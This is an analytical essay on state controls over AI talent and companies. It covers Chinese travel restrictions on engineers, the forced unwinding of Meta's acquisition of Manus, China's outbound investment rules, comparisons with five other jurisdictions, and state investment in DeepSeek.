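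Travel restrictions are least effective at protecting information that can be sent over the internet, such as a method an engineer means to sell. They also protect little when an engineer only wants to discuss a published paper. At DeepSeek, they mainly protect what the company doesn't publish, such as failed experiments and plans for the next model. That information is valuable, but the restrictions also cost the engineers who know it the chance to learn from other people's failed experiments.

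The effect of losing that contact on Chinese developers will depend on how many trips officials refuse. Colleagues can present the papers if officials turn down a few founders each year, but if officials refuse most senior researchers, foreign laboratories will have less reason to plan joint work with people who may be unable to attend meetings.

The larger harm may come from how officials choose people. Bloomberg's sources said officials list people based on their importance to the country, so engineers become more likely to lose the freedom to travel as their work improves. A doctoral student in Beijing who hopes to work in California therefore has a reason to go before joining DeepSeek. A founder has a similar reason to set up in Singapore before the company has anything officials want to protect. Bloomberg also warned that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose between staying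 home and leaving earlier in their careers.

The restrictions may also discourage researchers in America from returning to China. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI, and other Chinese companies want people with similar experience. Anyone considering such a move must now ask whether they would need permission to visit friends, or perhaps children at school, in America. If the report about families is accurate, the restrictions could also affect their spouse. Few people may turn down a job for this reason alone, but Carnegie's figures suggest that few were returning from America anyway, so losing even a small number would matter to China.

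No published data separate the effect of the restrictions from the effects of pay, American visa policy and the growth of China's own industry. Only the government could run a fair test, which would compare people on the list with similar engineers who are not on it. The test would also have to include people who left early to avoid being listed, who would be easy to miss.

Nusca reports that Damien Ma, director of Carnegie China, told a Singaporean newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. Chinese developers can offer high pay and a chance to work on leading models. They find it harder to offer ample computing power, which many researchers want at least as much, while advanced chips are scarce.

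## How China stopped the sale of Manus

In 2026 Chinese officials combined several powers to undo the sale of the start-up Manus to the American company Meta. Manus had Chinese founders but a Singapore headquarters. It makes an AI agent that can write an app or research a market with little supervision. Much of the company's value lay in the software that coordinates other AI models, so China was trying to keep know-how and people more than model weights.

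### From Beijing to Singapore

Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, a company founded in April 2022, reportedly developed the first version of the agent. The founder, Xiao Hong, still owned 28% of that company in early 2025. A second company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., had existed in Singapore since about 2023. This history comes from a legal analysis published by Chambers, which relies on press reports for details missing from official records.

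Manus launched in March 2025 and that spring raised $75 million in a funding round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. In July it moved its headquarters to Singapore. Chambers cites reports that most of the staff in China moved too, while *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) mentions layoffs in China. By December Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

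On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never published a price, but press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports that the sale closed that month, so Meta already owned Manus when Chinese officials announced that they would examine the deal.

### What officials did, and on what basis

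| Date (2026) | Who acted | What they did | Legal basis given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | MOFCOM | Announced an assessment of the sale | Five areas of law, with no finding under any of them |
| March (reported) | Not known | Told two executives not to leave China | None published |
| 27 April | Security review office at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Banned the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it | Unnamed "laws and regulations" |
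| By October (reported) | Not known | Lifted the travel limits | None published |

MOFCOM said in January that it would check the sale against the rules on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border mergers. It isn't clear that Manus had broken any of them. For example, Chambers points out that the export catalogue's entry on AI interfaces covered only those designed for Chinese and China's minority languages.

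The two executives were Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao. Chambers says the Wall Street Journal, which reported the restriction in March, described it as guidance rather than a formal exit ban. The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) uses a term for official border controls, which suggests a stronger measure. MOFCOM said it knew nothing about the restriction. The September rules on exit bans didn't yet exist.

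The April decision was a single sentence that gave no reasons. It came from an office that the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, runs with the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) to review foreign investment for security risks. ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* notes that the statement didn't name Meta. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) adds only that the office acted "in accordance with laws and regulations".

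The office's powers come from the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since January 2021. Foreign investors must notify the office before they take control of a business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Kenneth Zhou, 2026) explains that a full review has three stages, lasting 15, 30 and 60 working days, and that the office can extend the last one. It can then approve the deal, approve it with conditions or ban it. If the deal has already gone through, the office can order the parties to restore the previous situation. They can't appeal to a court or a higher agency.

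Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks this was probably the first published ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under these rules. Neither Meta nor Manus appears to have said whether it notified the office. The rules let the parties consult officials, change their plans or accept conditions, so Chambers infers that the ban followed failed talks. This is plausible, but nothing in the decision confirms it.

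### How Chinese law reached a Singapore company

On paper, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. Chambers reconstructs how Chinese officials could nevertheless treat this as foreign investment in China:

1. Engineers in China had built the first version of the agent, and a Chinese company had employed them.
2. The office banned the acquisition of the "Manus project", not of shares in the Singapore company. This wording let it treat the work in Beijing, the move and the sale as parts of one continuous business.
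3. The Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China made "directly or indirectly". Under the 2021 measures, control includes strong influence over a company's staff or technology as well as a majority of its shares.

The third step is the weakest, because the law still requires the investment to be in China. According to Zhou, the founders had shut down their Chinese operations. If so, it is hard to say which Chinese business Meta acquired, even indirectly. The Beijing company may still have owned some of the code, or officials may have thought the technology had left China unlawfully. They did not explain this in the decision, and Chambers accepts that its account is a reconstruction.

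The Chinese government couldn't itself cancel shares in a Singapore company, but it had power over people and companies that could help reverse the sale. Xiao and Ji were in China and reportedly couldn't leave. Tencent, one of Manus's main earlier shareholders, is a Chinese company, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. Singapore didn't obstruct the reversal. According to a July headline in Caixin, Singapore said the affair had broken no local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns.

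### Undoing a finished sale

By April, Meta had paid for Manus and absorbed its staff (Quartz, 2026). In June, Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and told employees to phase the product out, while Manus's founders looked for $1 billion to help buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026).

On 11 August Manus told its users that it was separating from Meta. It said it would delete the data that certain users had created since the day the sale was announced, and gave them until 23 August to copy it. It cited "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" without identifying them. Deleting this data would not remove what Meta's engineers had learned about the agent in several months of working with its makers. No public evidence shows how much of that knowledge Meta kept.

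Manus became independent again on 1 September under Xiao, Ji and their co-founder Zhang Tao. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reports, citing market sources, that earlier shareholders, including Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan (formerly Sequoia China), bought the company back for $2 billion. It doesn't name Benchmark among the buyers. If the report is correct, Meta recovered roughly what it had paid. A person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that the original investors had already made their profit when Meta bought them out.

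On 8 October Manus announced that it had raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion. This valued the company at up to $3.5 billion before the new money, about 75% more than its shareholders had reportedly paid Meta a few weeks earlier. The source who spoke to Lianhe Zaobao said that Chinese investors now owned most of Manus and called the outcome good for everyone, which ignores the gain Meta would have made by keeping the company.

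Manus still has its overseas headquarters in Singapore, and Xiao has again travelled between China and Singapore. But all 17 jobs the company advertised in October were in Beijing, and it is reportedly preparing a product for the Chinese market. It doesn't appear to have said how many of its earlier staff stayed.

### What Order No. 837 requires of a founder

Premier Li Qiang signed State Council Order No. 837 on 5 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. It is the first State Council regulation to cover Chinese investment abroad as a whole. Earlier ministry rules couldn't impose fines, according to *PRC’s First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) by the law firm Freshfields.

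The order clearly covers the kind of move Manus made, but the government didn't write it simply because of Manus. According to the ministries' official explanation, which doesn't mention Manus, a law on outbound investment was already in the State Council's plans for 2025. The State Council approved the text on 17 April, ten days before the ban.

Suppose a founder in Hangzhou and her 30 employees have built an AI agent. She wants to move the business to Singapore and perhaps sell it to an American company in a few years.

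**Moving the technology.** If she gives the code to a new Singapore company in return for shares, she has made an outbound investment, even if no cash leaves China. The order covers individuals as well as companies, so she or her Chinese company must complete any filing or approval the rules require. *China issues revised administrative measures for outbound investment* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that the NDRC's revised procedures, which took effect on 1 December, also cover individuals and replace rules from 2017. *China's NDRC issues updated outbound investment rules* (Chu, 2026) reports that projects in sensitive countries or sectors need approval in advance. Its examples of sensitive sectors include weapons development but not AI.

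Officials can conduct a security review of any outbound investment that may affect national security. The order doesn't give a timetable or list the technologies they will examine, although Freshfields expects AI to be among them. The founder would be wise to ask officials before announcing the move.

A founder who moves her engineers to Singapore may need a technology-export licence if they will use or teach controlled methods there. Moving Chinese users' data there can require separate approval.

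The order also covers later sales of overseas assets. Even if officials approve a company's move overseas, they can review its sale to an American buyer years later, and the buyer may face a foreign investment review like the one that stopped Meta.

*China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026), by the Hong Kong law firm Charltons, sets out the penalties. Officials can order an investor to abandon a prohibited investment, sell the assets and give up any unlawful gains. An investor who refuses faces a fine of 0.5% to 1% of the amount invested, and officials can fine each responsible manager 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $14,000). If someone obstructs a security review or ignores its result and endangers national security, officials can also ban them from investing abroad for one to three years.

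The fines are small for a successful start-up, at most $100,000 on a $10 million investment. A forced sale would be much worse, particularly if the founder had to find a buyer quickly. Foreign buyers don't face these penalties, but they could lose what they bought, as Meta did. The consultancy Risk Advisory therefore advises investors to check how an asset left China as well as who owns it (O'Mahony and Zhao, *How deep does China look?*, 2026).

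The order appears to leave one route open. It applies to investors "within China", so a founder who settles in Singapore, raises money there and only then writes the code has probably not made an outbound investment. But she would have to start without her Hangzhou team and could not safely bring over anything it had built.

### Limits on American money

Founders who stay in China may find it harder to raise money from Americans. Around the time of the Manus decision, Chinese agencies told prominent AI companies, including Moonshot and StepFun, to refuse American investment unless they had prior clearance, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz. ByteDance reportedly faces similar limits. The agencies don't appear to have published a rule, so smaller start-ups can't easily tell whether the instruction applies to them.

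Since January 2025, US rules have also limited American investment in certain Chinese AI systems, so a deal may need to satisfy both the US and Chinese governments.

China still allows some foreign-currency investment. One of the two lead investors in Manus's October round was IDG, which Lianhe Zaobao describes as a long-established dollar fund. The reported limits concern American investors, and a fund can raise dollars from investors in other countries.

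### Lawful protection or a warning?

Chinese lawyers who defend the ban argue that Manus grew out of Chinese research and talent, and that moving its headquarters didn't change that. The Chambers analysis, written from the perspective of a Chinese disputes lawyer, adds that China supplies start-ups with data, affordable engineers and cheap electricity, and gets little in return if the best ones sell themselves to American companies. It also warns that a large American company might buy a promising competitor simply to remove it.

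Other governments have taken similar action. America's 2020 order to ByteDance over TikTok followed a review of a purchase completed almost three years earlier. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, because of its likely effects in Europe. China's 2021 measures predated Manus's move, so its founders and Meta could have known that an indirect acquisition might need a review.

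Others see the ban mainly as a message. Dylan Loh, a political scientist in Singapore, said Beijing wanted to send "a clear signal" that it would do more to stop talent, technology, data and capital leaking out in strategic fields such as AI (NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026)). The secrecy supports this reading. The Manus founders received a one-sentence decision with no appeal, and no authority has acknowledged the limits on their travel. By contrast, the European Commission and the American courts published detailed reasons in their cases, and ByteDance could take its case to the Supreme Court, although it lost.

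The two readings are compatible, and the Chambers author, who supports the ban, also calls it a warning to those who come later. Stopping the sale may well have been lawful, but without published reasons other founders can't tell how much research done in China would lead Beijing to block a sale. A company that wrote its first prototype in Beijing and everything else in Singapore doesn't know whether it may sell itself to an American buyer. This uncertainty probably deters more founders than a clear rule would, including some whose technology Beijing doesn't care about keeping.

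There is little evidence of what other start-ups have done since. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* described a chilling effect on founders, but no published figures appear to show how many have cancelled a move, turned down a foreign buyer or left China earlier than planned. The NDRC's new procedures are also only a few days old. Manus is a poor guide to how others will fare, because it had well-known founders, large revenues and shareholders who could reportedly find $2 billion in a few months. A smaller company whose sale Beijing blocked might run out of money before anyone bought it back.

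## What the arrangements show about state and industry

Officials gave no reasons for ordering Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, and Meta could not appeal. British ministers also blocked a Chinese-backed venture from buying assets from the graphene company Versarien in the year to March 2026, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI. But that buyer could have asked a court to review the decision.

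In South Korea, anyone who leaks a listed technology abroad faces at least three years in prison. The country therefore fits poorly with the common description that China commands its technology companies while its rivals advise theirs, although the Manus order and Britain's free security guidance do fit it.

### The same questions in six places

The table compares the main instruments in each place, leaving out ordinary trade-secret law.

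| | UK | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is sensitive? | The company, when it follows advice; a minister, for takeovers | The ministry that holds the information | Government committees and the trade minister | The National Science and Technology Council | The Commission recommends; national governments decide | Commerce and science ministries for exports; unknown for travel |
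| Can the company refuse? | Advice, yes; takeover orders, no | Yes, but it then sees no secrets | No, if it owns listed technology | It has few duties; the law mainly binds thieves | Recommendations, yes; takeover decisions, no | No |
| Who pays? | The company, with subsidised reviews for small firms | The company, for secure facilities | The company, with some state help | The company | The company | The company |
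| What follows a breach? | Nothing for ignoring advice; up to 14 years in prison for theft linked to a foreign state | Up to five years for leaking state secrets | At least three years for leaking core technology abroad | Up to 12 years for economic espionage | Depends on the member state | Fines, forced sales, exit bans |
| Can a court review it? | Yes | Courts try leaks; staff who fail a check complain in writing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a ban on a foreign takeover; no known route for travel approvals |
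| What does the company get? | Advice and contact with government experts | Access to state secrets | Heavier sentences for thieves; help with permits | Heavier sentences for thieves | Little that is specific to AI | Engineers who find it harder to leave |

Companies everywhere pay for most of their own protection. Japan most clearly offers them something in return, although no company had accepted the offer by the end of 2025. No published Chinese rule gives developers anything in return for travel restrictions. The restrictions do help developers keep engineers whom foreign competitors might have hired, which benefits the employers more than the engineers.

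The right to go to court gives companies less protection than it appears to in national security cases, because judges seldom overrule ministers on these matters. In 2024 the High Court in London rejected a challenge from the investment company LetterOne, which the government had ordered to sell a broadband provider. Ministers still had to defend that order before a judge, whereas no one had to do so in the Manus case.

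### One developer in six cities

Suppose a developer with 150 employees has trained a language model with 2.2 trillion parameters, using 3 × 10²⁵ operations and only private investors' money. It has never published the weights and does no military work. An American competitor offers one of its engineers a job in California, an American bank asks for a copy of the weights to run on its own servers, and an American technology company bids for the whole firm. The law treats these proposals very differently depending on whether the developer is in London, Tokyo, Seoul, Taipei, Paris or Hangzhou.

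#### The job offer

The engineer can accept the job in five of the six cities. The employer may be able to enforce a contract that delays a move to a competitor, and can go to the police if the engineer takes files. In *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Alexander Yen calls it "unthinkable" for Western governments to restrict researchers as much as China has.

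South Korea and Taiwan have special rules on staff, but these don't apply here. South Korea's rules are for companies with strategic technology, and Taiwan's cover only visits to mainland China by people working on mostly state-funded projects.

An engineer in Hangzhou breaks no export rule by accepting a job in California, but an office that nobody has publicly identified may have to approve the trip. If the engineer teaches a restricted method in California without a licence, they could be barred from leaving China on their next visit home.

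#### The copy of the weights

The bank's request would probably not need an export licence in the United Kingdom, Japan or France, because the control lists there don't appear to cover the weights of ordinary commercial language models. It also wouldn't need approval under the core-technology laws in South Korea or Taiwan, because neither law's list includes such models.

British ministers could still examine the deal. The National Security and Investment Act covers purchases of assets as well as companies, including intangible assets such as software, and the Versarien case concerned both tangible and intangible assets. Ministers might well block a purchase by a Chinese defence contractor, but would have little reason to block one by an American bank.

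The EU's AI Act, which applies in Paris, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The model's developer must therefore protect it against theft, and would be wise to write strict security terms into the bank's contract. The Act also applies to developers outside the EU that offer such models there.

The Hangzhou developer would have to register the deal before sending the file. If China adopts its October draft unchanged, the developer will need an ordinary export licence, because the model has more than 2 trillion parameters. The bank could avoid the wait by using the model online.

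#### The takeover bid

Governments intervene much more in the sale of a whole company. In the UK, the buyer may have to notify the government and wait for clearance. The current rules cover only some uses of AI, but the government plans to focus them on companies that create or modify AI systems, according to its consultation response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). Ministers can also call in a deal for review when notification was not required.

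Most British deals go through quickly. The Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) reports that ministers cleared 95.6% of the 1,220 notifications they reviewed in 2025–26 without investigating further. They issued nine final orders, eight of which allowed the purchase to proceed with conditions.

Japan requires advance notice of many foreign purchases of software companies and can block them. In Taiwan, a foreign buyer needs approval from the government's investment office. South Korea's core-technology laws wouldn't apply to a company with no listed technology.

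France already reviews foreign takeovers of AI companies. From 17 January 2028, every EU country will have to screen bids for developers of models that pose systemic risk or that suit defence or space uses. The new regulation, examined in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026), lets the Commission give an opinion but leaves the decision to the national government. According to Baker McKenzie's *The revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026), officials must finish the first stage within 45 days, hear the investor before deciding against it, and explain their decision. They may prohibit or undo a purchase only as a last resort, after considering remedies such as limits on the buyer's access to sensitive technology.

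The Hangzhou company must register before a foreign buyer takes control. Security reviewers can then ban the purchase without publishing their reasons. After the Manus case, an American bidder would probably not even reach that review.

A buyer that expects the British government to object to an acquisition could instead hire the developer's 20 best engineers. Competition law sometimes covers this. In 2024 Britain's competition regulator treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the team at Inflection AI as a merger, but cleared it. Security screening is harder to apply if the engineers resign one by one. This leaves a large gap in the protection that Britain, France and Japan offer small AI developers, whose value depends heavily on what their staff know.

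### Commands outside China, bargaining inside it

China's rivals also use compulsion, not just advice, and the plainest evidence is Korean and Taiwanese criminal law. A Taiwanese court sentenced an engineer to ten years in prison over secrets he had obtained for a Japanese supplier. Most of this coercion targets people who steal secrets, and the companies they steal from usually welcome it. South Korea goes further by requiring some owners to get approval before selling their own technology.

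The US government has given orders to the developers themselves. Its June 2026 restriction on two Anthropic models was at least as abrupt as the Manus decision, and the government didn't publish that order either. Later that month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, then released it broadly on 9 July after more tests. A White House official insisted that "no such permission is required or granted" (Hogue-Spears, 2026, *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*). But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic suspend two models worldwide to comply with an order, so it had good reason to agree to the request.

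Hogue-Spears, who has written a book on Chinese AI, argues that China is the more open of the two about releases. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion. They can read these requirements and prepare for them. Baidu released its Ernie Bot 16 days after the rules took effect, and providers had filed 346 services by April 2025.

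China's chatbot rules mainly serve to control what Chinese users read. The measures that keep engineers and companies in China are much less open. The government hasn't published its travel approvals or its reported limits on American investment, so companies can't prepare for them as they can for the chatbot rules.

Chinese developers have some influence, and reportedly got many of their requests into the draft export catalogue. They could bargain over its entries because the government had a draft to show them, whereas an engineer who has to ask an unnamed office for permission to attend a conference has no text to negotiate.

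Research on Chinese business explains why informal instructions work. In *Beyond Ownership* (2015), the legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued that large Chinese companies are similar in their closeness to the state and their part in its policies, whether or not the state owns them. A private developer may depend on the government for export licences, public contracts and permission to list its shares, and it could lose any of these by refusing a request about travel. American developers face some of the same risk because the Pentagon buys AI and the Commerce Department controls exports, but they can sue the government.

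Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai argued in *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (2022) that the Communist Party's growing control over private business made foreign governments suspicious of Chinese companies in general. Those governments tightened investment screening and export controls, which made Beijing feel less secure. On this account, allied states are partly reacting to China when they adopt compulsory measures. British figures are consistent with this, but they also show that suspicion of China can't be the whole explanation. According to RUSI, buyers associated with China accounted for 30% of the deals that ministers examined in depth in 2025–26, compared with 52% for buyers associated with Britain and 23% for American ones (a deal can count under more than one country).

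### State money in DeepSeek

Chinese state investment in private AI developers may not settle whether the state or the company is in charge. DeepSeek is the best test, because it had long refused outside money and relied on the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reports that the company changed course in 2026 to pay for computing capacity and better staff benefits.

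DeepSeek's first funding round, in June, raised about 50 billion yuan (roughly $7.4 billion). *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang put in around 20 billion yuan himself. Many had expected the state's chip fund to lead the round instead. The other investors bought into a partnership that Liang manages. They have no votes and can't sell for five years, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, which relays a report by The Information that Reuters couldn't verify.

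The report named one exception, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which Fortune (2026) describes as a vehicle of Beijing's AI policy. The fund invested directly in DeepSeek, got voting rights and can sell its stake at any time. EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* puts its contribution at 1 billion yuan, about 2% of the round. At a valuation of 350 to 400 billion yuan, that would buy between 0.25% and 0.3% of the company. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, summarises a report that Liang kept full voting control. This seems to conflict with the fund having voting rights, but the state's holding is so small that the difference hardly matters.

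State-linked companies invested much more later in the year. The second round raised nearly $16 billion, partly from what The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* calls some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* identifies them from company records. The round's investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through another partnership. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, and an entity under the state-controlled broker Citic Securities each supplied about 7.7% of the money, which implies that each indirectly owns about 1.3% of DeepSeek. State-owned China Telecom also invested. The records don't show whether these investors have voting rights.

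DeepSeek gets capital, as well as shareholders who run large data centres and may become customers. State backing could also help with its planned Shanghai listing, which Chinese regulators must approve. DeepSeek hardly needed the national fund's billion yuan, since Liang alone invested 20 times as much, so the fund's presence probably mattered more as a sign of official approval.

The state gets a share of any profits and, through the national fund, a vote. As a shareholder, the fund may also see information that a private company doesn't have to publish. It isn't known whether the fund has a board seat or a veto. A state body that bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 did get a board seat, so a small stake can give the state disproportionate influence.

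The reported restrictions on DeepSeek's staff, and on investors' access to its leaders, began by March 2025, more than a year before the first known state investment. The government evidently didn't need shares to protect DeepSeek's secrets, which supports Milhaupt and Zheng's argument that ownership is a poor guide to state influence in China. The shares could still harm DeepSeek abroad, because a foreign official who wants to ban its models from government computers can now cite a state shareholder with voting rights.

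### Why the systems differ

Legal tradition explains little about which instruments governments choose. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have closely related civil-law systems, but only South Korea and Taiwan have special laws for listed technologies that private companies developed for themselves. Law does limit how far governments can go. South Korea's constitutional freedom to choose an occupation restricts what the government can ask of engineers, and Japanese privacy rules stop employers from using clearance results to guard commercial secrets.

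The ownership of the leading developers matters more, particularly in Britain. If ministers ordered Google DeepMind to keep its engineers in London, its American parent company could do its new hiring in California. Advice and voluntary agreements suit a government whose most important developers can expand abroad. China's leading developers are mostly Chinese-owned, with their staff and customers largely at home, so they are much less able to resist government demands.

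Dependence on foreign staff and money also discourages governments from imposing strict controls. RUSI describes a conflict in British policy since 2024 between protecting strategic industries and attracting investment, including from China. Yen argues that Britain, America, Canada and Australia became centres of science because talented people were free to come and to leave. He recommends better funding, but would let governments ask for cooling-off periods or repayment from people trained with public money. China can be stricter because it trains many AI researchers at home, and DeepSeek raised its $16 billion largely from Chinese investors.

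Taiwan complicates this explanation. Foreign investors own most of TSMC, and heavy sentences for stealing its secrets don't seem to have put them off. They have no reason to object, because the law protects their company from theft. Investors and engineers are more likely to stay away when a government limits their right to sell or leave.

A country's position in the field best explains what it protects. South Korea and Taiwan list the chip processes in which they lead but have done little to protect AI models, where they trail. Japan's early-warning rules cover materials and components. The United States, which has the strongest models, cut off foreign access to two of them. China is close behind, and so far it lets foreigners use its models while holding on to the companies and people who make them.

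If that explanation is right, Beijing should share its models less freely as they improve. Hogue-Spears expects it to favour monitored online access over downloadable weights once a Chinese developer has a model with dangerous hacking skills. The decision on open release would be the hardest, because open release has been China's most successful way of winning users abroad. The explanation would look wrong if Chinese models took the lead and still received automatic licences for open release.

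The possible causes are hard to separate in China's case, because its developers are near the frontier, mostly Chinese-owned and able to raise money at home. South Korea may prove a better test. It already has compulsory technology laws and its own developers, and the government plans to fund a frontier model. If that model succeeds and the trade ministry then adds such models to its list, Korea's position in the field will have changed, but its legal tradition and the ownership of its companies will not.
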